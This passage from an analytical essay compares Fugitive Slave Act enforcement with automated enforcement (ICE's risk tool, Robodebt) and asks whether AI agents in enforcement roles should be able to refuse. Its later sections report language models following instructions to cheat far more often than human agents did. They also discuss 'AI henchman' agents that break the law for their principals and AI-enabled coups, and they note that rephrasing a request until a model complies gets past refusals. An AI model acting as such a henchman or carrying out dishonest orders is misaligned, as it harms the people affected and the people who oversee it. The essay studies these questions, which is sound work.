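Procedures do not always favour the group Congress meant to help. When the federal government changed how Medicare, its health insurance programme for older people, paid doctors, the responsible agency invited public comments on its plans. It then responded more to physicians who expected lower fees than to those the new system was supposed to benefit. The Fugitive Slave Act's procedures were much more one-sided, because they barred the alleged fugitive from testifying.

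Deck-stacking best explains what happened inside the hearings. The high remand rate does not prove this, because claimants could choose sympathetic officials. Better evidence comes from cases in which officials received information that the Act had not excluded. George Meeker released Moses Johnson because of a written description, and Jacob Sweitzer released Calvin Jones on the word of Black residents. Judge John Kane, who had little sympathy for people who resisted the Act, released Tamor Williams on similar testimony only weeks after ordering Stephen Bennett back to Maryland. These cases suggest that what an official heard could change his ruling even if his attitude stayed the same, which made the ban on the alleged fugitive's own testimony especially damaging.

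Lipsky, Brehm and Gates are more helpful in explaining who held hearings and how long they took. The Act did not penalize commissioners for avoiding claims or set a timetable for hearings, so their own wishes had much more influence on both.

Officials' own preferences don't fully explain their decisions, because many of Wingert's commissioners also considered how their neighbours would react. Samuel Watson of Detroit feared for his income and reputation. He was responding to a penalty, as principal-agent theory would expect, but it came from the people around him rather than from Congress.

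The evidence on marshals weakly favours the theory of sanctions. They faced a $1,000 fine and made few of the known refusals, but they also had fewer chances to refuse.

The Act's procedures also affected who was willing to serve. Commissioners who disliked the new duties could resign, so more of the work fell to men like McAllister, and claimants sometimes had no commissioner. A milder law might have kept more of the reluctant commissioners in office, but it would also have given them more reasons to release people.

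### Whether the Act discouraged escapes

Slaveholders also cared about people who might escape in the future. Hummel and Weingast estimate how much the risk of escape reduced a person's sale price. If *V* is the price with no risk of escape, *p* is the yearly chance of a permanent escape and the interest rate is 10 percent, then:

*price = (1 − p) × V × 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + p)*

For a man priced at $1,200, a 1 percent yearly risk of escape lowers the price to $1,080, and a 5 percent risk lowers it to $760. The risk was highest for young men near the free states. Hummel and Weingast put it at 5.68 percent for such men in Delaware in 1850, compared with 0.02 percent in South Carolina. The formula helps explain why slaveholders near the border wanted a stronger law even though only a tiny share of enslaved people escaped each year.

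They think the Act discouraged escapes. Census returns recorded 1,011 permanent escapes in 1850 and 803 in 1860, although the enslaved population had grown by more than a fifth. At the 1850 rate, there would have been 1,248 in 1860. The gap between Richmond and Charleston prices for enslaved young men also narrowed, from 17 percent in the late 1830s to 6.5 percent in the late 1850s, as expected if escape from Virginia had become harder.

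This is suggestive, but the effect is hard to attribute to the Act. Some of the decline may reflect incomplete census returns, as an antislavery newspaper pointed out in 1861. The estimated risk fell in Delaware but rose in Missouri, from 0.34 to 0.43 percent, although the same Act covered people who fled from both states. Slave prices also depended on demand for labour. Since the authorities sent back only 107 people in the decade, any large deterrent effect must have come mostly from fear of capture or private seizures.

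### Who was responsible for the result

Dividing a task among many officials can make it hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. In a 1980 article, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. No single official's contribution seems large enough to make that person answerable for the whole.

Section 10 of the Act divided responsibility among officials, almost by design. A court in Virginia could record that a man had escaped and owed service without seeing the prisoner. A commissioner in Boston could then find that the prisoner was the man in the record, without asking whether the Virginia court had been right. A marshal took the prisoner south because he had orders to. Together they had sent a person into slavery, though each could say that he had decided only a small part of the matter, or nothing at all.

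Thompson argued that each official should answer for what he knowingly contributed, and that the involvement of others does not excuse him. He was particularly sceptical of the defence that somebody else would have done the same. That defence was sometimes false in fugitive cases, as the decline of slave hunting in Harrisburg after McAllister left suggests.

In *Justice Accused* (1975), Robert Cover asked why judges who opposed slavery nevertheless enforced laws that supported it. In his view, they faced a conflict between conscience and their duty to apply the law, and they eased it by exaggerating the importance of formal rules, treating legal reasoning as mechanical, and placing responsibility on somebody else. Cover still thought the duty was real. In a passage quoted in *The Antislavery Judge Reconsidered*, he wrote that such a judge had to choose "between liberty and ordered federalism",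 or between liberty and other legitimate limits on his role.

Cover treated the Act's constitutionality as well established by the 1850s. *The Antislavery Judge Reconsidered* argues that the question was still open, so the law did not force this choice, and points instead to judges' fear for the Union. For example, Justice Samuel Nelson told a grand jury in 1851 of his "deep conviction" that the Union depended on confidence that free states would return fugitives.

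The objection is convincing for the first judges to consider the Act, especially given Lemuel Shaw's concession about the judicial-power argument. It is weaker for later lower-court judges because, as the article itself accepts, federal district judges had to follow the circuit courts once they had upheld the law.

Cover's account of how judges avoided responsibility can still hold after this correction, because a judge who could have ruled the other way would have had more need to exaggerate his duty than one whom the law really compelled. Cover's account does less to excuse commissioners, who could decline fugitive cases or resign without a fine. Curtis regretted having to decide Sims's case, but Charles Sumner, also a commissioner in Boston, never took a fugitive case.

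## Automated enforcement systems that narrow discretion

The Act had no effect until an official applied it. Many agencies now use software for part of the work of applying the law, which moves discretion from the official handling a case to the people who design the software.

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced this change in two Dutch agencies. They began with Lipsky's street-level bureaucracy and added two later stages. In a screen-level bureaucracy, an official still handles the case, but a computer determines which facts the official enters and often proposes the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer decides ordinary cases, and an official reviews one only if somebody objects.

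Dutch student grants went through all three stages. At first, officials estimated parents' incomes and used their own judgment to decide which students were poor enough to qualify. The agency introduced computers in the mid-1960s, and automating each step required it to standardise the earlier ones. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposed decision. After 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided who received a grant.

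Traffic fines changed more suddenly. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver go with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign was missing. Then cameras and a central collection agency took over, the fines became fixed, and a missing sign no longer reduced them.

Someone still had to decide what vague legal terms meant and which government records to link. The designers of the grants system turned the rules on travel expenses into a formula, and a Dutch court later rejected their interpretation. When a designer misreads a rule, the error affects every case to which the system applies it, not just the cases one official handles.

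### The case for automation

The old grants office was not especially fair. Officials gave one female student less money because she could sew her own clothes. A department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Bovens and Zouridis point out that an expert system, a program that applies legal rules to the facts of a case, would not base a decision on seeing a student's car through the window.

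The commissioners of the 1850s varied even more. An alleged fugitive's chances depended heavily on whether he came before Sullivan or Richard McAllister, and claimants could choose between officials. If a program had treated identical claims the same way, claimants would have gained nothing by choosing.

There is some evidence that automation also improves accuracy. Bovens and Zouridis cite a 2000 study by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that decisions followed the law much better when an expert system fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the system covered only part of the decision, because civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that screen-level bureaucracy may be the worst of the three arrangements.

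The argument for automation is strongest when the law is a simple rule, such as a fixed fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit. It is weaker when the law requires an official to weigh a person's circumstances. Consistency can also hide a mistake. If one of ten officials wrongly rejects every valid application, applicants can notice the error by comparing their results with other people's. If a single program decides every case and makes the same mistake, ten times as many people are wrongly rejected, and none of them can find a similar application that was approved.

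### A risk tool that stopped recommending release

United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains many people while immigration courts decide whether the government may deport them. The law requires ICE to detain some of them but lets it release others, on conditions or on a bond of at least $1,500, if they are not dangerous and are likely to attend their hearings. In January 2013 ICE introduced a program called the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide to help its officers decide whom to release.

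Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, describe how the program works. An officer interviews the person and records any special vulnerability, such as pregnancy or serious illness. The program checks whether the law requires detention. It then scores the person's danger to the public, using the number, severity and dates of past offences. It also scores the risk of flight, which originally depended on factors such as family ties, a stable address and having a lawyer.

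The program converts each score into a low, medium or high risk and looks up a recommendation for that combination. At first there were four:

- detain without bond
- detain, but offer release on a bond of a suggested amount
- release
- leave the decision to a supervisor

The officer accepts the computer's recommendation or gives reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor makes the final decision. This is a screen-level bureaucracy because a person can still overrule the computer.

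ICE removed two of the four recommendations: bond in February 2015, under President Barack Obama, and release in June 2017, under President Donald Trump. The Department of Homeland Security confirmed the 2017 change in a statement quoted in ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, saying it had wanted to align the process with an executive order against "catch and release".

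From 2015, ICE also based the flight score mainly on when a person had entered the country, so recent arrivals could no longer count as low risk, whatever their family ties. According to Koulish and Evans, ICE judged the program by how often supervisors overrode it, and its designers adjusted it to reduce disagreement. In New York, the override rate for people who posed little danger to the public rose from about 15 percent in February 2017 to almost 40 percent in May. The rate fell quickly in June, when the program stopped recommending release, but that change did not make the program any better at predicting who would flee.

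### Release rates before and after

In February 2020 Jose Velesaca, whom ICE was holding in New York, sued over what his lawyers called a secret "No-Release Policy". The trial judge in *Velesaca v. Decker* (Hellerstein 2020) relied on an analysis of ICE's records by David Hausman, a political scientist working with the plaintiffs.

| Decisions by ICE's New York office | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
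|---|---|---|
| Everyone: released | 16% | under 2% |
| Everyone: offered bond | 13% | under 0.1% |
| Low risk on both scores: released | 40% | 3% |
| Low risk on both scores: offered bond | 7% | 1% |
| Low risk on both scores: detained without bond | 53% | 96% |

ICE denied having such a policy. One of its New York officials swore that officers considered each person individually, that 2,108 of the 2,477 people they arrested in fiscal year 2019 had a conviction or a pending criminal charge, and that more released people nationwide were missing their hearings. Hellerstein answered that these facts could explain a sudden fall in releases only if they had changed sharply around 2017, which ICE did not claim. On 31 March 2020 he ordered the New York office to stop using stricter practices than it had used before 6 June 2017. His order was preliminary, so he found only that the plaintiffs were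 likely to prove their case.

The table makes the 2017 software change look more influential than it was, because the first column combines several years. Koulish and Evans report that among people the law allowed ICE to release, the New York office detained 60 percent without bond in 2014 and 94 percent in 2016. The figure for 2018 and 2019 was 98 percent. Most of the increase therefore came before the software stopped recommending release. Officers were also already rejecting many of its release recommendations in spring 2017.

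In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) gives a better estimate of the effect. He compared decisions made just before and just after ICE's change on 5 June 2017, and found that the chance of release, with or without bond, fell from about 10 percent to about 5 percent. ICE had also made the program refer two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors, so the program now recommended detention in more than 90 percent of cases.

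Officers did little to compensate. They had overruled well over half of the program's recommendations to release people, but almost never its recommendations to detain them. Overruling a detention recommendation remained almost as rare after June 2017. When more officers did try to release people, supervisors overruled them more often. Hausman suggests that officers may have deferred to the program because they answer to superiors, unlike the judges who set bail in criminal cases.

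### How the risk tool compares with the Act

The closest equivalent in the Act is the unequal fee in section 8. A commissioner could refuse a certificate, and an ICE officer could recommend release, but each had a reason not to. The commissioner would earn five dollars less, and the officer would have to write an explanation and get a supervisor's approval. Section 8 was public, but ICE changed its program without announcing it, and the change became known through reporters and a lawsuit.

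Immigration detention and a certificate of removal under the 1850 Act had very different effects on the person. Detention is custody during a civil case, though people can lose their jobs and homes because of it, and Velesaca's lawyers argued that it had worsened his post-traumatic stress and depression. A certificate of removal sent a person into slavery for life, and any children a woman had afterwards were also enslaved.

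Detainees could also ask an immigration judge to reconsider ICE's decision, and a board could reconsider the judge's. According to the lawsuit, judges granted bond to about 40 percent of the detainees whose requests they heard, although detainees could wait weeks or months for a hearing. ICE arrested Velesaca on 30 January 2020, and a judge refused him bond on 4 March because of his drink-driving convictions. In 1850 no court could reconsider a commissioner's certificate or order commissioners as a group to change how they decided.

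Even after winning in court, the plaintiffs had to ask Hellerstein in December 2020 to enforce his order. According to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, a press release from the plaintiffs' side, an ICE official had revealed that the agency was still using the altered program. The case moved into settlement talks in 2021, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*. Nguyen reports in the Davis Vanguard, a local news site, that the court then approved a settlement guaranteeing a fair assessment to people the New York office arrested.

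### Detention by memo

In July 2025 ICE took away much of its officers' discretion over releasing detainees, without changing any software. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants* quotes guidance that acting director Todd Lyons sent to all employees on 8 July. Lyons told them that a different section of the law now applied to every "applicant for admission", a term the government used for people who had crossed the border unlawfully, even years earlier. Under the guidance, ICE could release these people only on parole, which is temporary permission to be in the country, and immigration judges could not give them bond hearings.

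It is unclear whether officers still use the Risk Classification Assessment for these people, but a recommendation could do little for someone the officer had almost no power to release. The memo also removed the appeal that had allowed the program's mistakes to be corrected, so the memo resembled the Act more closely than the program had.

The important difference is that judges could still release people through habeas corpus. A letter from the Office of Rep. Jayapal (2026) says that more than 300 judges had rejected the policy by February, though that count comes from opponents and leaves out judges who accepted the government's reading. An appeal document published by the National Immigration Project (2026) describes three people who had each lived in the United States for over a decade. District judges released them and barred ICE from detaining them again without a hearing on whether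 they were dangerous or likely to flee. The government appealed. By contrast, in 1851 Justice Woodbury returned Thomas Sims to the marshal as soon as a commissioner had ruled against him.

### Robodebt

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt used automated calculations to reclaim welfare payments. The government tested it in 2015 and expanded it in 2016. A computer compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight while on benefits with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. Previously, staff had looked into mismatches and could ask employers for records. Under Robodebt, the computer sent the person a letter asking them to explain the difference.

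If the person did not reply or could not produce old payslips, the system usually spread their annual income evenly over the year. This method, called income averaging, is accurate only for people with steady earnings.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The full benefit is A$500, and she loses 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in a fortnight. She earned nothing while claiming, so she was entitled to the full amount. Averaging assumes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight:

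*supposed overpayment = 13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850*

She owes nothing, but the calculation produces a debt of almost A$6,000. The benefit rates here are invented, but Robodebt made the same error. Many welfare recipients had casual or seasonal work, so the method was least reliable for the people it covered.

Although the law required the government to establish that a debt existed, Robodebt in effect made recipients prove that it did not, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. Someone whose former employer had closed might be unable to do so.

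In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan did not fit the existing legislation, but officials went ahead without changing the law. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

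Robodebt was close to a system-level bureaucracy, since many people received a debt notice before any official had examined their case. Some staff saw the problem, including Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who explained the errors to the head of her department in early 2017. But she could not stop the letters the way Sullivan had stopped a hearing. Under the Act, an official had to decide every claim, but once Robodebt's designers had chosen averaging, the computer could apply it hundreds of thousands of times.

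### Where the likeness to Robodebt fails

Robodebt most resembles the Act's reliance on *ex parte* papers, because both treated a document prepared without the accused person as enough to prove the case. An averaged income had the same weakness as an affidavit, since it could show a debt whether or not a person with uneven earnings had reported them honestly.

But Robodebt let people contest a debt, although it put the burden of disproving the debt on them. A recipient who found her payslips could send them in and cancel the debt, whereas the Act barred James Hamlet from answering the claim against him at all.

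The harm also differed in kind from that of the Fugitive Slave Act. Robodebt took money from people who often had little, and the fear and shame it caused were sometimes devastating. But a government can refund money, and a person wrongly accused of owing A$6,000 does not lose her freedom or her family.

Recipients could appeal debts raised under Australia's Robodebt scheme, but appeals were slow to fix the scheme because each success helped only one person. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled in several cases that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The government kept using the method and did not appeal to a higher level, which could have produced a public ruling.

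A court challenge ended Robodebt. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato. By then, according to Justice Bernard Murphy's 2021 judgment in a class action, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Murphy approved a settlement that provided A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds and cancelled debts. After the Royal Commission uncovered more about what officials had known, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval.

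Holmes recommended that agencies tell people when they use automated decisions, explain them in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules. Bovens and Zouridis had proposed similar measures in 2002, along with hardship clauses that would let an official override the program when its result was plainly unjust. Publishing the rules would probably have exposed income averaging early, because anyone who had worked for only part of a year could have seen the mistake. It would have helped less with the ICE program after 2017, because the agency had deliberately removed the option of release and confirmed this to reporters.

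### Facial recognition on the street

Both systems applied rules that people had written. Immigration officers now also use artificial intelligence to identify people. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory of its AI systems includes Mobile Fortify, a phone app that lets an officer photograph someone's face and search government databases for a match.

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told the news site 404 Media in October 2025 that ICE officials had described a match by the app as a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status. He said they had told his committee that an officer could ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicated otherwise. Thompson is a critic of the agency, and his account does not show how often officers do this.

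If he is right, the app resembles a section 10 record, which also outweighed any evidence the prisoner could offer. But a section 10 record did not settle the prisoner's identity, which is what a face match is used to do. ICE's reported rule lets officers disregard a birth certificate but does not require them to, so it gives careless officers more freedom without restricting careful ones. Someone the app misidentifies can still show the birth certificate to an immigration judge or a federal court, though perhaps only after time in custody.

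## Whether an AI in an enforcement role should be able to refuse

The Risk Classification Assessment and Robodebt could not decline a case, because they only applied the rules their designers had written. Developers are now building AI agents, which carry out whole tasks on a computer. An agent that can read a statute and a file of evidence could do much more of a commissioner's work, and its developer can train it to refuse some of that work. The Act's history gives a reason to want this, since officials who declined the office, delayed or left town did much to slow its enforcement.

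### The lost-check argument

The worry about replacing such officials has four steps:

1. Enforcing an unjust law on a large scale takes the cooperation of many people.
2. Some of them will refuse, stall or resign.
3. AI agents can replace them, and will not refuse unless somebody designs them to.
4. Replacing them therefore removes a check on unjust enforcement.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes a similar argument about coups. People who want to seize power have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI that did the work of those soldiers and officials could let a small group seize power without them.

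*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) extends the concern to ordinary government. It uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to whoever instructs it and breaks the law whenever doing so would help that person and is unlikely to get them into trouble. A human official who breaks the law may go to prison or face a lawsuit. An AI henchman isn't deterred by the threat of such penalties against itself, so its main reason to obey the law is to protect its boss.

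Their example is a prisoner who will lose his sight unless he takes a medicine every day for a month. He insults a guard, and the warden punishes him by forging a doctor's note that stops the medicine. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. But that statute applies only to a "person", so he cannot sue an AI warden that does the same thing. The medical staff are not liable because the forged note deceived them, and in some states the government itself is immune, which leaves the prisoner with nobody to sue.

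The warden broke the law, whereas a commissioner who sent someone south was usually obeying it. Still, northern states prosecuted some officials who enforced the Act, so officials also had to fear legal trouble, but a state could not have arrested a computer program.

### What the commissioners' record adds

The record of the 1850s only partly supports the claim that unjust enforcement needs many people. Four commissioners accounted for half of all renditions, and a claimant needed only one commissioner. Samuel Carpenter's refusal to issue warrants in Cincinnati did not help a person who came before Edward Newhall in the same city.

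The shortage of willing officials mattered more for the scale of enforcement. Federal officials sent back only a tiny share of the people who escaped. Expense and vigilance committees explain much of this, but so do the limits on Richard McAllister, who could work in only one town and lost his law practice and nearly his house there. An agency could run copies of an AI as willing as McAllister in every northern county, as Story had wanted to do with commissioners, and the copies would not face the personal losses he did.

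Some officials refused, but many did so for reasons an AI agent would not share, such as Samuel Watson's fear for his income. A developer could train an agent to object to injustice, but that would replace only the part of the check that came from conscience, not the part that came from neighbours.

AI agents might also replace only some of the people involved. O'Keefe and colleagues define an agent by its ability to do what a person can do at a computer, and they note that robotics has progressed more slowly. An agent could therefore issue a warrant, examine documents and write a ruling, but people would still have to make the arrest and guard the prisoner. Those people could refuse, but the marshals who did this work under the Act had less legal freedom than commissioners. An officer who receives an order from a computer may also know as little about the case as the medical staff in the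 prison example.

### Many copies of one official

Commissioners differed in their dispositions, while copies of one AI model would share most of theirs. This uniformity could help or hurt a person claimed as a fugitive.

Suppose a claimant can reach ten commissioners, and each has a 10 percent chance of being willing to hear the claim, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is willing is:

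*1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65*

Now suppose that copies of one model hold all ten offices, with a 10 percent chance that training has made the model willing. The claimant's chance of finding a willing official falls to 10 percent, because if one copy refuses, the other nine will too. Differences among officials helped claimants as long as they could choose whom to ask.

But the government chooses the model. If it can test ten models from different developers, each with the same 10 percent chance of complying, it again has a 65 percent chance of finding one that would comply. It would need to find such a model only once, because it could then put that model in every office, and no claimant would be refused. The choice of official that the Act gave to claimants would pass to whoever buys the software.

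Real models are less uniform than this. The same model may accept one wording of a request and reject another, so an agency that got a refusal could rephrase and try again. If a model complies 79 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who needs only one certificate has about a 99 percent chance (1 − 0.21^3) of getting it within three attempts.

### How often machines carried out dishonest instructions

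The best evidence that machines refuse less often than people comes from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), a set of 13 experiments published in *Nature*. Most of them used a test of honesty in which a participant rolls a die ten times and reports each result, earning from one cent for a reported 1 up to six cents for a reported 6. Because nobody else sees the die, participants can earn more by lying.

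In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Those who used a machine told it what to do in one of three ways, which had a large effect on their honesty:

| How the rolls were reported | Share of participants who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| The participant reported them | 95% |
| The participant wrote an exact rule for the machine | About 75% |
| The participant picked example data to train the machine | About 50% |
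| The participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without spelling out the dishonest act. An official at an enforcement agency could do the same by giving an AI agent a target, such as maximising removals, and would never have to tell it to ignore a birth certificate.

In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary English for both human and machine agents. Another 975 people then acted as the human agents and earned more if they followed the instructions. The machine agents were four language models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. The 390 writers were not noticeably more likely to ask machines to cheat than to ask people.

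The AI models followed instructions to cheat more often than the human agents did. When told to cheat on every roll, Llama complied 79 percent of the time and the other three models 98 percent. The researchers repeated the test with a game in which participants reported their earnings for a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. The models complied less often with instructions to evade the tax, but still did so about 60 percent of the time. Across the two games, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money.

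Köbis and colleagues also tried to make the models refuse. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked less well than a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, and the ban worked best when the researchers added it to the end of the user's instructions. This is discouraging for law enforcement, because someone would have to foresee each kind of wrong and write a ban on it. The agency giving the orders might also control the instructions meant to contain the ban.

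These experiments are good evidence that a model's willingness to refuse depends on how people build and instruct it, and that nobody should assume it will match a human's, but they do not show how an AI commissioner would behave. Lying about a die for a few cents is plainly dishonest, while the Act told commissioners to do something Congress had made lawful. The human agents were strangers with little at stake, so officials who could lose their jobs might refuse less often. Developers have since replaced all four models, and newer ones may refuse more or less often.

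In another result that recalls the claimants of the 1850s, participants who could choose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls preferred dishonest agents. They chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people.

### Law-following AI and a valid but unjust law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that governments use only "law-following AIs", agents designed to refuse illegal orders. Such an agent would still serve whoever instructs it, but only within the law. A shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), argues that officials should verify that an agent is law-following before giving it government power.

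They prefer this to training agents on a developer's own ethical values for two main reasons. Elected legislatures make the law, so it has a better claim to bind everyone than the opinions of a company's staff. People also agree more about where to find the law than about ethics, and courts can settle disputes over what the law means.

A law-following commissioner would have avoided some abuses under the Act, such as McAllister's questioning of prisoners during their hearing. But because the Act was a valid federal statute, the same commissioner would also have kept James Hamlet from testifying, accepted a section 10 record as conclusive, and issued a certificate whenever the claimant's proof was satisfactory.

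A law-following AI might have enforced the Act more fully than the human commissioners did. O'Keefe and colleagues want an agent to act as if the law imposes real obligations, not just penalties to avoid. Watson and Phineas Wilcox could turn away claims because the Act did not penalise commissioners for doing so. An agent that took every legal duty seriously would have heard those claims.

The proposal leaves some room for a different result. O'Keefe and colleagues do not think law should be the only limit on an AI agent beyond its instructions, and they do not rule out moral reasoning. They accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. They have not settled which laws an agent must follow, but they give priority to central parts of constitutional, criminal and tort law. An agent that followed only those laws might have been free to decline a fugitive claim, though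 they would not have required it to.

O'Keefe and colleagues' argument from democracy is also weaker for the Act than for most statutes. Enslaved people could not vote, and neither could most free Black men, yet the Constitution counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when it gave their states seats in the House. A law gains little authority over people from a legislature that excluded them. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the law's moral legitimacy is imperfect, but an AI agent would need a way to recognise when the imperfection is serious enough to matter.

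When the law is unsettled, whether an AI agent refuses could depend on how it interprets the law. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the agent predict how a court would rule. In April 1851 such an agent would probably have sent Thomas Sims back to slavery, since courts had upheld the 1793 Act for decades. An agent that interpreted the Constitution for itself might have accepted Robert Rantoul's argument that only judges with life tenure could decide such a claim, and refused every certificate. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about this second method because an agent that acted on unusual legal conclusions could destabilise the law. In this case the unusual conclusion would have protected people, but an agent could just as easily reach one that harmed them.

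### What developers tell their models

Some AI companies publish rules that go beyond obeying the law. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, adopts the lost-check argument. It asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. In the constitution, many hands are a safeguard because each person involved can refuse, whereas Dennis Thompson saw them as a way for officials to avoid blame.

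It is unclear whether this rule would have covered the Act. Congress passed the law through its ordinary procedure and published it, and nobody used it to seize power. The ban on appeals might count as a sign of illegitimacy, since it removed a check on the commissioners. But a model looking for a coup could easily have missed a statute that harmed a few people at a time with the courts' approval.

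OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, ranks the company's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build products with the models, then those from users. Its September 2025 version lists forced labour, persecution and mass surveillance among the harms the models should never be used to facilitate. Returning someone to slavery clearly falls under forced labour, whether or not a statute allows it, so on this point a list of forbidden harms would have been more useful than a test of legitimacy. The weakness of a list is that its writers must anticipate each harm. In 1850 many northern lawyers would have called returning someone to slavery the return of a person who owed service, as the Act did.

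Both documents are company policy, and a company can change its policy or make an exception for a large customer.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, punished Anthropic for refusing to make such an exception. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to the company's later court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026), the department insisted in September 2025 on using Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

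The department said it could not let a private company dictate how it used its tools in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the military makes operational decisions. He replied that the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* (2026). He also argued that current AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

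On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. The department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court, and the courts reached opposite results.

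On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic. The statute in her case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she held that this did not describe a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith. She also found that the government had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. She concluded that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" (Fortune, 2026).

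On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government. The statute in that case also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter. Judge Henderson, dissenting, warned that the government could now treat any contractor as a risk for enforcing restrictions the government disliked, even lawful ones.

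The two courts could read the two statutes differently without contradicting each other, but they disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin found that it had punished Anthropic for speaking out. The appeals court found no connection between the company's advocacy and the ban, partly because the department had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of such advocacy.

The dispute continues. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because that court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

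The dispute concerns military contracts, and a company's limits on broad kinds of use differ from an official's refusal to act in a single case. But the phrase "all lawful uses" raises the same problem as the Act. The two sides disagreed about who may rule out a use that the law allows. The department did not claim a right to use Claude illegally, so a rule against illegal orders would not have settled the argument.

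A government can always buy from another company, just as a claimant could avoid Charles Sumner and go to George Ticknor Curtis. If the September ruling stands, the government can also exclude a supplier from its contractors' work for training its model not to do certain things. Other developers would then have a strong commercial reason to leave such limits out of models they hope to sell to the government.

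### Objections to machine refusal

A human official who refuses has to answer for it. Wilcox's neighbours knew that he had ridden away from two claimants, and he had to explain himself afterwards. An AI agent has no reputation or salary to lose, and it currently has no legal duties. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares telling AI to follow the law to telling cows to follow it, since the law places duties only on persons. O'Keefe and his co-authors want to give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether this would be legally and technically workable.

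Until the law changes, a machine's refusal is a decision by the company that trained it. Few people work for these companies, and nobody elected those who do. Their attempts to build in values can also go wrong. In early 2024 Google adjusted its Gemini image generator to show a wider range of people, and it produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. O'Keefe and colleagues use this episode to explain why they trust the law more than developers' values.

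The most serious objection is that refusal can defeat good laws as easily as bad ones. The Civil Rights Act of 1866, which protected freed people, also relied on commissioners. A commissioner in the South who ignored complaints under that law would have looked much like one in the North who avoided claimants before the war. Anyone who wants officials to be able to refuse has to accept that some will refuse to protect people.

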